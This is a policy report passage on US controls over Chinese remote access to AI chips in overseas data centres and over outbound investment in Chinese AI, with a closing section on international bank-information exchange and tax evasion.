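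The 2009 opinion mattered little until BIS restricted AI chips in 2022. From then on, a Malaysian operator with no Chinese owner could buy Nvidia servers without a licence and rent them to a company in Shenzhen that could not buy them itself. Some customers and uses were still prohibited, but a company was not barred from renting simply because it was Chinese.

There is a separate dispute over whether Chinese companies could also buy chips abroad during part of this period. Exporters had doubted whether the ownership test still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended in May 2025. A year later, BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

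Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though it reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. Going by the official dates, 18 months looks too long, since little more than a year passed between the end of the Diffusion Rule and the guidance.

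BIS has been less clear about rentals that began before its new rule. In November 2026 it called the control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing controls did not cover it. But according to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely.

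The ownership test covers chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent, so a government lawyer might argue that a data centre built for one Chinese tenant always held its chips for that tenant, whoever owned them. An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion could then face legal trouble over purchases it made years ago.

### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

BIS did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced the rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. ChinaTalk's figure of one million is therefore the best one for the total. It would be a little over a third of the newsletter's rough estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies use.

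Electricity capacity gives a rough check on ChinaTalk's million. If half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, as people in the industry told Teoh, that is 700 megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws around 12 kilowatts, or 1.5 per chip, so 700 megawatts could run at most about 470,000 H100s. B200s do about 2.5 times the work for slightly more power, so the same buildings filled with B200s could supply about a million H100-equivalents. The real number must be well below either figure, because cooling and ordinary servers use some of the electricity. Still, Malaysia alone could plausibly account for a large part of ChinaTalk's figure.

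Figures for single companies are scarcer. One of the loans that banks held up in November was $300 million for Nvidia chips in Thailand that Tencent was expected to use. At the average price Epoch AI uses, that would buy nearly 10,000 processors. The larger loan, for ByteDance's supplier in Malaysia, would presumably also pay for buildings and power, so it cannot be converted into a number of chips.

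Megaspeed's share is the largest unknown, because nobody has published a list of customers for the processors that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, far more than the $4.6 billion of imports known by November 2025.

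### What the new rule requires

The November rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It applies to anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the chip is going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 such countries.

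The licence requirement in section 744.24 applies wherever the data centre is, so an operator cannot avoid it by moving from Johor to Osaka. American operators have no general exemption. The exclusion for American-owned buyers applies only to the separate licence requirement for five countries. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore import servers without that licence, but it needs one under section 744.24 if it plans to rent enough of them to ByteDance. BIS will review applications case by case.

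"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the rest of the export rules. BIS also requires sellers and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether they are under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

The licence requirement continues after delivery. An operator that imports 5,000 chips for local customers needs its own licence before signing a Chinese tenant a month later, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS also removed an allowance that normally lets people re-export foreign-made products with only a little American content. A Taiwanese server containing a covered chip therefore stays under the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

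BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next, saying they pose less of a threat to national security.

Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to operators that plan to expand but much less so to those that already have all the chips they want. The public can comment until 19 January, so BIS has time to change the terms before the deadline.

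### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,980 × 8). The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the model, because BIS set the threshold in units of speed. BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200. Reaching the threshold would take more than 571 of any of these chips, which is consistent with the figure for the H100. If a B200 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, about 300 are enough. That is a little over four 72-processor systems like the one Bloomberg traced to Shanghai.

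At $25,000 a chip, 760 H100s would cost about $19 million. Their servers would draw a little over one megawatt, less than a thousandth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. This is a small installation for the industry, and banks were financing far larger projects in 2026.

A company can train a large model on 760 H100s, but slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100 but slower links. That run would take about five months on 760 chips. The leading models of late 2026 almost certainly need much more computing power, so the threshold limits who can train the next generation but still allows work that was close to the frontier two years earlier.

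The limit also applies to computing speed, regardless of how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a year gets 9,000 chip-months and stays below the threshold. Another that rents 3,000 for two months gets 6,000 chip-months, but its supplier needs a licence. A limit on chip-hours would have captured total use better, but operators would have had to keep and report usage records.

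It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for the computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese "companies", which suggests adding all such customers together, while Wiley describes computing power supplied to "an entity". BIS's own introduction uses both forms. Suppose ten Chinese companies each rent 700 H100s in one building. Their combined use is more than nine times the threshold, but nobody needs a licence if each customer counts separately.

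### Ways round the rule

If each of the 300 servers held eight H100s, the engineers with the hard drives would have had 2,400 chips with a total TPP of about 38 million, three times the threshold. But the tenant on the contract was a Malaysian company with Malaysian directors, and the rule works only if someone finds out who was behind it. With a shell company, that is as hard for the operator as it is for a server distributor.

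An operator has more chances than a chip distributor to find out who is using the chips, because a distributor may deal with a buyer only once, while an operator deals with its tenant for months. It can see who pays, where the log-ins come from and who brings in the data. It can also cut off a tenant's access, although the tenant keeps any model it has already downloaded. But the operator loses rent if it finds a reason to turn the tenant away, so it may choose not to look. The user is even harder to identify when an intermediary rents capacity and sublets it. The words "directly or indirectly" cover that case, but they can be enforced only if somebody learns of it.

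A company could also split its work across several data centres, but the rule partly covers this. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that spread one training run over five sites would have to link them, so BIS would count them as one.

Running a finished model doesn't require connected sites, because each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and serve its customers with 7,000 chips. The rule would catch this only if the authorities could show that the sites were working as one. BIS says it wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but the linking test is much better suited to training.

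One careful company might manage by splitting its rentals among ten or twenty sites, but splitting could not preserve the whole market. Dividing a million H100-equivalents into blocks of 760 would take more than 1,300 sites, each with an operator willing to take a Chinese customer.

The exemption for recommender systems may be easier to abuse. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the online retailer Alibaba both need a lot of computing power to recommend videos and products, and both also develop large AI models. They could use the same processors to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. To detect this, the operator would have to know what its customer's programs were doing, and cloud companies generally promise not to monitor that.

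The foreign direct product rule brings nearly all advanced chips from Taiwan under American law, so Chinese-made processors are the main alternative outside the rule. A Chinese cloud company could install them in Malaysia, but it would gain little, since they would work just as well in China.

Section 744.24 also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. The licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. Wiley says the new rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. However, American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia with a court's permission, which they cannot do in Johor.

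### Objections and early effects

BIS published the 132-page rule as an interim final rule, without asking for comments first, and said the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS must now answer exporters' questions and judge their applications under a text it did not write. It has put a list of frequently asked questions on its website.

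The hurry may have been political. Shortly before publication, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department had been facing criticism, which the rule could help it answer.

Companies will submit detailed objections during the comment period, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as the main points for them to raise. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could do that either to keep its other business clear of the licence requirement or to keep each Chinese cluster under 12 million TPP, and the two would look much the same from the outside.

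China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China has used its own export controls as a bargaining tool before, most recently over the suspended ownership rule for listed companies.

The lenders' new caution affects data centres not yet built. There is no comparable evidence yet about the capacity that Chinese companies were already renting. Operators can lawfully keep supplying it until 17 February while they wait for a licence, and BIS has not said how many have applied.

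## How AI investment passes through financial centres

Chinese AI companies need money to pay for chips and rented servers, and some of it comes from abroad. Since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in them. Much foreign investment in Chinese companies passes through the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong or Singapore. This money is harder to trace than a smuggled server because customs forms usually name the country where a server was made, while investment statistics mostly record only the first foreign company that receives the money.

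### Where the statistics put the money

Suppose American investors pay $100 million for new shares in a Cayman company. The company passes the money to its Hong Kong subsidiary, which spends it on a laboratory in Shanghai. American statisticians record $100 million of investment in the Cayman Islands, and Chinese statisticians record $100 million from Hong Kong. Both follow international standards, and neither records any American investment in China.

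In *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows*, Coppola, Maggiori, Neiman and Schreger (2021) estimated how much of each country's investment in tax havens was really in firms from elsewhere. They combined several commercial databases to match the world's traded shares and bonds with their issuers' ultimate parent companies, then applied these matches to the published holdings of investment funds.

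For example, official figures might show that Americans hold $500 billion of Cayman shares. Funds that publish their holdings own $100 billion of these, and $60 billion of that is in firms with a Chinese parent. The method therefore reassigns 60% of the total, or $300 billion, from the Cayman Islands to China. This assumes that other investors hold a similar share in Chinese firms. If only 40% of the other investors' $400 billion were in Chinese firms, the right figure would be $220 billion.

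"Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows" found that official statistics for 2017 understated American holdings in Chinese firms by nearly $600 billion. The statistics also overstated China's net claims on the rest of the world by about 50%, largely because statisticians count the Cayman parents of Chinese companies as foreign. Similarly, Brazil's state oil company, Petrobras, borrows through a Dutch subsidiary, so buying its bonds can look like investing in the Netherlands.

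*China in Tax Havens* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same group, found that Chinese firms accounted for more than half of the equity issued in tax havens and about a fifth of the corporate bonds outstanding there. Twenty years earlier, Chinese firms had raised a negligible amount through havens. Both state-owned companies and technology firms used the havens.

*What Is Real and What Is Not in the Global FDI Network?* (Damgaard, Elkjaer and Johannesen, 2019) estimates that almost 40% of the world's direct investment, meaning stakes of at least 10%, sat in corporate shells with no real business. That was about $15 trillion. Some countries report separately how much of their incoming investment goes into such shells. In those countries, the share going into shells rises with the ratio of foreign investment to GDP, and the paper uses that relationship to estimate the share elsewhere. Luxembourg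 is the extreme case, with about $4 trillion of direct investment, or some 60 times its GDP.

These methods are much less useful for young AI companies. A start-up's shares have no market price and rarely appear in a mutual fund's published holdings, so studies of traded securities do not cover them. Direct investment statistics do not separate AI from other software, and they generally exclude stakes below 10%, which may be all a venture capital fund buys. Some of the money recorded as foreign investment in China is Chinese money that was sent to Hong Kong and back.

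### Holding a Chinese company by contract

Chinese law limits or forbids foreign ownership of many internet businesses. Since the web portal Sina listed on Nasdaq in 2000, lawyers have used a structure called a *variable interest entity* (VIE) to get around these rules. In a VIE, foreigners control a Chinese company through contracts instead of shares.

The founders set up a Cayman company, which sells its shares to foreigners. It owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a subsidiary in mainland China. The founders or other Chinese citizens still own the operating company, which holds the Chinese licences. The operating company signs a contract to pay most of its profit to the mainland subsidiary as fees. Its owners pledge their shares to the subsidiary and give it their voting rights and an option to buy the shares if the law ever allows this.

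An American who buys Alibaba shares in New York owns part of a Cayman company, which has contracts with the firms that hold the licences. If the Chinese owners of those firms broke the contracts, the Cayman company would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get round a Chinese limit on foreign ownership. Regulators in Beijing have tolerated such arrangements for more than two decades, and since 2023 they have required companies that use them to file with the securities regulator before listing abroad.

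### What the US investment rule covers

The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to American companies and their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. It forbids some investments and requires investors to report others within 30 days, but Treasury does not approve individual deals.

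For AI, whether an investment must be reported or is banned depends mainly on how much computation the target company used to train its systems. Investors must report a stake in a Chinese developer that has used more than 10²³ operations to train a system, and may not invest if it has used more than 10²⁵. The threshold for the ban is 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. Treasury also bans investment in systems meant for military use or mass surveillance, however much computation their training used.

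The upper limit was high enough that, on this test alone, an American could have bought a stake in DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, and only had to file a form. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion parameters active at a time and that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which puts V3 at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the limit.

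The rule also requires the target to be Chinese, but the target can be registered elsewhere. A Cayman company counts if its headquarters or principal place of business is in China. A Singapore company also counts if Chinese citizens or companies together hold at least 50% of its shares, votes or board power. This total excludes the holdings of Chinese citizens who are also American citizens or permanent residents.

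Treasury applies a separate test to holding companies. A company might move its headquarters to Singapore and sell most of its shares to Europeans, but still control an AI developer in Beijing through shares or VIE contracts. Treasury treats the Singapore company as covered if the developer accounts for more than half of any one of its revenue, net income, capital expenses or operating expenses. A company with customers worldwide could therefore remain covered because most of its operating expenses are for engineers in Beijing.

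Americans have duties for any foreign company they control, which generally means holding more than half of the votes in the company or on its board. Treasury treats everything a controlled company holds as held by its parent. If an American firm owns 60% of a Singapore company that owns 60% of a Cayman company, it controls both, although its economic interest in the Cayman company is only 36%. If it owns exactly 50% of the Singapore company, it controls neither. An American firm that advises a Cayman investment fund also counts as the fund's parent, even if it owns no part of the fund.

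### When an investment is caught

The table shows how the current rule treats different ways of putting money into a hypothetical AI developer in Shanghai. A Cayman company run from Shanghai owns the developer, which has used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model.

| Investor and route | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A California fund buys 10% of the Cayman company | Prohibited |
| An American company's 60%-owned Singapore subsidiary buys the stake | The American parent must take all reasonable steps to prevent it |
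| A Singapore fund buys it, with $50 million from an American pension fund | Prohibited for the pension fund if it knew when it joined that the fund was likely to invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology, unless it has certain contractual assurances |
| The same fund, with $1.5 million from one American | Generally excepted |
| A Singapore fund with no American money but an American partner | The partner may not help to decide on the deal; the fund can go ahead |
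| The Cayman company lists its shares, and Americans buy them on the exchange | Excepted, if the buyers get no unusual rights |

The exceptions for limited partners, who put money into a fund but do not manage it, leave the most room for avoiding investment controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) describes an exception for certain fund stakes of $2 million or less. If 40 Americans each put $2 million into a $200 million Singapore fund, the exception could cover all of them, even though together they supply 40% of the fund's money.

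The exception for contractual assurances has a different weakness. Suppose the same fund plans to invest $100 million in Chinese AI and $100 million elsewhere. It can promise its American investors that their $80 million will go only into the other deals, and make the Chinese investments with its remaining $120 million. The Chinese companies get the same $100 million they would have got without the promise. The rule still has some effect if the fund would have raised less without the Americans, or if it lacks enough other deals to absorb their money.

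Investors cannot escape the rule by failing to ask who owns a company. Treasury will consider what an investor would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and whether it deliberately avoided finding out. Checking ownership is easier for an investor than for a server distributor, who may get only a signed form. A venture capitalist normally sees a start-up's full list of shareholders before investing, so gaps in public registers of beneficial owners matter less.

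A company can also stop meeting the 50% ownership test as it grows. Suppose Chinese founders hold 60% of a company that has really moved to Singapore, and American investors buy new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged total. The founders then hold 48% (60% × 0.8). The rules cover this purchase because the company was still majority Chinese-owned when the investors agreed to it. They may not cover the next purchase if the founders' votes and board seats have also fallen and no other Chinese shareholder brings the total back to 50%.

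### The new law and the proposed rule

On 18 December 2025 Congress put the programme into law for seven years with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The law adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered. It keeps the exceptions for listed shares and some fund stakes, and authorises sanctions on certain firms with Chinese ties.

The most important change for third countries is in the definition of a Chinese company. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers a foreign company that is subject to the "direction or control" of a country of concern or of a company based there. Under this definition, the company in the dilution example might be covered even though its founders hold only 48%.

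Treasury proposed detailed regulations on 22 October 2026. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), they would treat a company as Chinese if a Chinese citizen or entity can direct its management by any means, including a contract. They would also treat the place where a company mainly does business as its principal place of business, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere.

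The proposal also drops the thresholds for training computation. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), it would ban American investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, which the administration now calls a "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group reads the definition as including agent software, robots and anything else that runs on a model. That removes a loophole, but it also puts makers of factory robots in the same category as developers of military models.

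American executives at foreign companies must already stay out of deals that the rule would prohibit for an American. Under the proposal, they would also have to tell Treasury about any reportable deal they knowingly direct.

Treasury's proposed outbound investment rule would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many purely financial ones, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). Treasury asked for comments by 7 December 2026, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then the 2025 rule stays in force, and the new one will not be retroactive (Wiley, *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*).

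Treasury has few people to enforce these rules. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). In July 2026, however, it fined an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had not reported investing $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics firm, according to the news digest AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions* (2026). A fine of more than twice the investment should get the attention of compliance lawyers, though $200,000 would be trivial to a large fund.

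### How other governments treat intermediaries

Investors from countries that do not restrict investment in Chinese AI can replace American investors. When Treasury issued the 2025 rule, it acknowledged that it could not estimate how often this would happen. The European Union has no comparable ban. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology since 2021, but the request was not binding. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls.

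Most screening laws outside the United States cover incoming investment, and they have had the same trouble with intermediaries. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, which had blocked the sale of a gravel company. The buyer was a Hungarian company owned, through companies in Germany and Luxembourg, by a company in Bermuda. The court held that the EU's screening regulation did not generally cover a buyer established in the EU, even if its owner was outside the EU. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to revise the regulation to cover such buyers.

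Britain has a simpler approach. Under its National Security and Investment Act, anyone who buys more than 25% of a British company in certain AI businesses must notify the government first. This applies to British buyers too, so a Cayman company cannot avoid notifying by hiding a Chinese owner. The drawback is that many harmless buyers have to file. The government has said it can also use the Act against some outbound investments, but only where a buyer gains control of a company or asset with a British connection.

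Taiwan treats an investor from a third country as mainland Chinese if mainland owners control it or hold more than 30% of it, a lower threshold than the United States uses.

### Manus

The best-known test of relocating a company is Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025.

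That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, where its parent company also registered. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as a way around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms.

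According to Rhodium Group, Treasury reviewed Benchmark's investment in Manus but struggled to justify the review after Manus had moved to Singapore. The move probably explains only part of that difficulty, because the press reported the review in early May 2025 and Manus did not become a Singapore company until that summer. Manus very probably counted as Chinese when Benchmark invested.

A bigger obstacle may have been the definition of an AI system. Ji Yichao, one of the founders, had said that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and on adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Under the 2025 rule, a company that builds a product on somebody else's model develops a covered system only if it designs or substantially modifies the model itself, and the system must also exceed the computation limit or be meant for one of the listed uses. Manus may therefore have been outside the rule when Benchmark invested.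 The proposed rule defines AI much more broadly, which would remove most of that doubt.

On 29 December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Manus had been valued at about $500 million earlier that year, so Benchmark's investment had roughly quadrupled on paper in eight months. Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards.

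By early May 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had cited national security in ordering Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. China Money Network says Beijing wanted to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. Although Manus was by then a Singapore company with an American owner, China could still put pressure on its Chinese founders and on Meta, which sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters.

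Meta complied. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of the product, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). That sum is at most half of what Meta had paid. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that the two companies had fully severed their operational ties.

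On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought it, and it gave them until 23 August to make copies. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the case a rare unwinding of a high-profile technology deal.

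Manus's founders were back in charge by early September, but its ownership was unsettled. Tencent was under discussion as its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). That would give a Chinese company the largest stake in a business that had left China with American money.

It is not obvious that Washington should want to prevent deals like Benchmark's. If the American rules are meant to keep money and expertise from strengthening China's AI industry, an investment that helps a team leave China arguably serves that purpose, and Beijing evidently thought so too. But an investor cannot be sure that a company will stay abroad, and Manus's move did not protect it from a Chinese order. The proposed rule takes the cautious approach and would cover a company in Singapore that Chinese citizens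 still direct. It would also make it harder for other Chinese founders who want to leave to raise American money.

China has since made leaving harder too. A new regulation on outbound investment introduces national security reviews and penalties that include personal liability, according to Freshfields lawyers in Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*. Those penalties are a greater threat to a founder with family or property in China than to a Cayman holding company.

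### Listing in Hong Kong

Chinese AI companies can also raise foreign money without relocating, by selling shares to the public in Hong Kong. The large language model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed there within a day of each other in January 2026. Zhipu raised roughly $560 million and MiniMax roughly $620 million.

American law treats Hong Kong as part of China for investment purposes, so a private stake in a Hong Kong AI developer faces the same restrictions as one in a Beijing developer. The law exempts publicly traded shares on any stock exchange. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and the Treasury rule forbids Americans to buy a private stake in any company on that list that does AI work the rule covers. But Americans could buy Zhipu's shares on the Hong Kong exchange as soon as they began trading.

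Treasury explains that it wants to stop investments that bring "intangible benefits", such as advice, contacts and a good name. Someone who buys a few shares through a broker supplies none of these. In ordinary trading, the money goes to whoever sold the shares, not to the company. But a company does receive the money when it first sells shares to the public, and the buyers may include large institutions whose names reassure others. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether such exceptions help China develop technology with military uses.

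The United States can ban Americans from buying listed shares. In December 2021 the Treasury added SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, to a list of firms whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy. SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong listing, excluded American investors and completed the sale before the end of the month. It raised about $740 million, close to the most it had originally sought, with help from Chinese state-backed funds. This is only one case, but it suggests that banning American buyers may do little to hinder a share sale that Chinese investors are willing to support.

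Investment through these listings would also be awkward to count by country. Zhipu is registered in mainland China and MiniMax in the Cayman Islands. If Americans bought the same amount of each company's shares on the same exchange, American statisticians would record the Zhipu purchase as investment in China and the MiniMax purchase as investment in the Cayman Islands.

### How much AI money takes these routes

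There appears to be no estimate of restricted AI investment passing through third countries comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. Chip analysts can start from counts of total and missing servers. Investment is harder to estimate because dollars in a Singapore fund have no serial numbers, and investors can replace them with euros.

CSET (2023), in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, counted 401 deals with American participants from 2015 to 2021, when such investment was legal. The deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period. That total includes the other investors' money. If Americans typically supplied a fifth of the money in each deal, their share was about $8 billion.

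When Treasury wrote its rule, it used the commercial database PitchBook to identify about 318 deals by 180 American investors in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology between 2021 and 2023. Treasury thought the data missed relevant deals, so it treated the average of about 106 a year as a minimum and tripled it for its cost estimate. A database that sorts companies by country could easily miss a Chinese company that had moved to Singapore.

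The US Treasury Department has since received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, according to its proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about 57 a year, a little over half of the earlier minimum. Notifications exclude deals that the rule prohibits, some of the earlier deals would not have met its definitions, and some investors have probably given up on Chinese technology altogether, so the difference does not show that investors are hiding deals. Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that may have been prohibited or that nobody reported, but it does not say how many.

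The individual deals are small compared with the chip trade. Benchmark's group put $75 million into Manus, and the Zhipu and MiniMax listings together raised about $1.2 billion from investors of all nationalities. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants sent at least $510 million of servers to China in about three weeks.

Treasury could produce a better figure than anyone else. Each notification must state the value of the investment and include a chart of the companies above the target and where each is registered. From about 100 such forms, officials could calculate how much of the reported money went through Singapore, Hong Kong or the Cayman Islands without naming any investor. The COINS Act requires a report to Congress on enforcement by June 2027, which would be a natural place to publish the result.

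## What exchanging bank information did to hidden money

Tax authorities were trying to find money hidden in financial centres long before any government restricted investment in AI. A French resident with money in a Swiss bank owed French tax on the interest, but French officials knew only what the resident declared, because Swiss secrecy law barred the bank from telling them about the account. Before the reforms of the 2010s, owners had declared less than a tenth of the financial wealth in tax havens, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a policy note for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris. Governments have since tried treaties, an American law and a worldwide reporting system, and economists have measured the results much more closely than anyone has measured hidden investment in AI.

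### Treaties for one taxpayer at a time

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened sanctions against any tax haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties for exchanging bank information. By the end of that year havens had signed more than 300. Under the standard treaty, a French official who suspects a taxpayer asks the Swiss authorities, who get the records from the bank and send them to France. The official must name the taxpayer and give grounds for suspicion, and cannot ask for a list of all French customers.

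That makes the treaties hard to use against a secret account. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts (Johannesen and Zucman, *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, 2014).

To measure the treaties' effect, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks. The figures showed how much the residents of each country held in the banks of 13 havens in every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Using a difference-in-differences design, they found that a treaty between a country and a haven reduced that country's deposits there by about 11%, relative to country-haven pairs without a treaty.

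This overstates how much money left, because some of it went to country pairs without a treaty. Suppose French residents hold €100 million in each of two havens and move €5 million from the one that signs to the one that doesn't. The first then holds about 10% less than the second (95 ÷ 105), although it has lost only 5% of its money. But perhaps half of all haven deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not threaten, so the tax evaders' response was stronger than the average.

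Hidden money mostly moved to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with that country. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits across the havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion.

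Deposits that banks place with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax, did not respond to the treaties. This suggests that a banking slump in the more cooperative havens did not cause the pattern. In Switzerland, at least, the treaties also did not lead owners to leave their money in place and start paying tax on it. EU residents with Swiss accounts could choose to declare their interest at home, and the share they declared grew no faster in countries that had signed a treaty. It was still about 10% to 20% in 2011.

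One such decision became public. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in 2009, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. He suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. (The money went back to France once the tapes came out.)

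A haven could satisfy the G20 by signing 12 treaties to exchange bank information, some of them with other havens, while a complete network would have needed about 11,000 treaties. The havens that signed the fewest gained customers, much as the countries that imposed no bans on Russia gained trade.

### The American law on foreign accounts

The United States took a different approach with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. Banks and other financial institutions worldwide must identify their American customers and report their accounts to the US tax authority, usually through their own government. An institution that refuses loses 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States. Few can afford that, for much the same reason that Turkish banks became wary of Russian payments. Almost all institutions agreed to report, and the first reports arrived in 2015 (Boas,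 Johannesen and colleagues, 2026, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*).

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) cites research on the side effects of FATCA. The research found that investment in American shares from tax havens fell, presumably because some Americans had been secretly investing at home through havens. It also found that more money went into property and art, which FATCA does not cover, and that more Americans gave up their citizenship.

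The United States sends much less information than it receives. It tells partner countries about some of the interest and dividends that their residents earn in American accounts, but not the account balances, and it does not look for the people behind shell companies. Countries without a reciprocal agreement with Washington get nothing (Tax Observatory, *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, 2026).

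### Automatic reporting by more than 100 countries

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD published in 2014, applies FATCA's method to many countries. If a Danish resident has an account in Singapore, the Singapore bank reports the balance, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to Singapore's tax authority, which forwards them to Denmark once a year. Danish officials don't have to suspect anyone or request the data. If the account belongs to a company that merely holds investments, the bank must also identify and report the person who controls it.

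The first countries exchanged bank data in 2017, and Switzerland followed in 2018. By 2022 the system covered 118 tax administrations and about €12.6 trillion of wealth, according to Parrinello. The United States, the world's largest financial centre, has not joined.

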